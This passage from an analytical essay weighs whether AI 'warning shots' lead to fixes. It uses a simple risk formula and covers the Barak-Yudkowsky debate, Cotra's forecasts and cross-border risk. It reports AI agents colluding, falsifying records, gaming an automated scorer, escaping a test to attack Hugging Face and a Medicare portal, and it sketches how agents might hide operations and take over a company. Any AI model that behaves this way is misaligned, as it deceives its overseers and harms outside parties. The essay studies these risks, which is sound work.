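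The formula leaves out prior control, which could prevent some incidents and make others less deadly, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island. With *q* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.05, the risk is 95 percent. If precautions cut *q* to 0.05 and nothing else changes, it falls to 51 percent. If *f* also rises to 0.5, it falls to about 10 percent. Anyone who accepts these numbers has reason to want both strict precautions and a free press.

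Incidents that nobody notices can't lead to a fix, so estimates of *f* based on known cases will be too optimistic. Racing also raises *q* when it leads developers to cut precautions. Even when a fix is made, it may remove one cause of accidents and leave others in place.

The least realistic assumption is probably that *q* stays the same as AI becomes more capable. Suppose instead that it starts at one percent and doubles with every incident, so that the eighth is certain to be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe before a fix is then 77 percent if *f* is 0.05 and six percent if *f* is 0.5. If the danger grows this way, openness is very valuable, but mainly in the early years.

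### Whether the large accident comes first

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that AI's abilities have grown quickly but continuously, so developers have "more than one chance to get it right". His *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Barak expects more accidents and harmful outcomes long before any AI could wipe out humanity, and he expects each new generation of AI to help people defend themselves.

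Yudkowsky replied that even with continuous progress, there is still a gap between failures people can learn from and cases where "failure kills the observer". A safety method has to work the first time it is used on an AI that could take over, without having been tested on one before. An AI too weak to take over has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

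Barak thinks this would require models to hide their intentions perfectly for several generations while still making mistakes at everything else, which he finds highly unlikely. Another participant in the discussion described how it could happen. AI systems might be able to conceal their aims reliably at a much lower level of ability than they would need to take over. Researchers would then catch only the systems that schemed clumsily, and would have to hope that methods developed on those also worked on the skilful ones.

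The many small incidents of 2026 fit Barak's forecast better than they fit a sudden first disaster. But all of them involved systems too weak to take over, so they cannot settle what would happen with systems strong enough to do so. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, before the attack on Hugging Face. He thought developers could improve their safeguards step by step along with their models, but said they were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet superhuman.

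Barak had become more cautious by March. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that alignment was improving too slowly to match the higher stakes, and that governments were not preparing. He thought the best news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, because scheming models would make alignment hard even to measure. Less than four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together and researching how to falsify their own records.

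Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of that attack, considers it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Writing in a personal capacity in August, she said the attack seemed more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months the best agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. After that first step, she thinks, the agents might draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually gain control of its research.

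Cotra worries about concealment. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim. Future agents might leave no evidence of what they did, or a company might play down what it found. Either would lower *f* at the first two steps, even if no incident did visible damage, and a free press would have nothing to report until much later.

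### What people do with a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning would help much even if it came. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they describe the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable causes and correct them, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without knowing exactly what went wrong inside. If that is right, the fourth step of error correction fails for scientific reasons, and it would fail in China as well as in the United States, even with better press coverage.

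People must also agree on what the warning means. The writer Gwern, quoted by a commenter under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, points out that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People have interpreted the attack on Hugging Face differently, for example. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack, and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. On her reading, the remedy is to run tests properly. Cotra thinks better isolation would have stopped the attack but not the agents' tendency to deceive.

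*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists what an event must do to produce effective limits on AI. Among other things, it must come early enough, make a strong impression, surprise people, and be clearly the work of AI. It must also lead people to oppose further development rather than buy more AI for protection. The July attack was surprising and clearly the work of AI, but it injured nobody. According to Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded partly by asking for $100 million to build defences with AI models.

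Still, the warning changed what OpenAI did. Mowshowitz quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in August that the company had slowed some frontier training and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.) This is better than the indifference Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

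Competition might soon force it to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. The harm therefore cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, and a warning that makes disaster look worse hardly slows the race. The warning can even speed it up if each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. A warning helps only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause. These results depend on the winner taking nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms go on competing, they do slow down when the danger is great enough.

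Even a good response can take years. In November 1988 a graduate student's experiment went wrong and released the Morris worm, a program that infected about a tenth of the internet. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that officials announced a new emergency response team within five weeks. But the team began with four part-time workers, and an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The article calls small accidents that people can understand "a gift", but if Cotra's forecast is even roughly right, there are fewer than 17 years to make use of the OpenAI accident.

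Governments can act before a disaster happens. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning shots* that they understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. He expects politicians to take AI just as seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives. His argument resembles Shih's about the Communist Party's fear of losing power, but it also applies to elected leaders. The nuclear example is only partly encouraging, because the governments that first understood the danger also hurried to build the bomb.

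### Accidents that cross borders

An AI system that escapes its developers can reach computers in any country, so each country also depends on how careful the others are. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking particularly of misuse, because criminals choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Accidents are a little different because careful developers can have them too, but less careful developers still account for most of the danger.

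Suppose a careful country has a 2 percent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe and a careless one has a 17 percent chance, as in the top row of the table. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19 percent. Eliminating the careful country's risk would lower this only to 17 percent, while halving the careless country's risk would lower it to about 10 percent. An American who completely trusts American laboratories therefore still has a strong reason to care about safety in Chinese ones, as does a Chinese citizen about safety in American ones.

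A careless developer can be dangerous even when it is behind. Gleave noted that the best open-weight models, though weaker than the leading closed ones, clearly beat the best models of a year or two earlier. So if a certain level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, a follower will reach it too. The leader could use its few months' head start to strengthen the world's computers against the kind of accident it now knows to expect.

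If the first accident at that level kills everyone, it will probably happen in the leading country, because that country will reach that level first. The outcome would then depend on whether someone there had the power to stop the work beforehand and used it, not on how open or secretive the follower was. No American agency currently has a power designed for that purpose.

Short also criticises Wildavsky for giving too little attention to who is harmed when other people learn by trial and error. Australians had no say in how OpenAI supervised the agent that broke into their Medicare portal, and they cannot vote out the American officials who decide what OpenAI must report.
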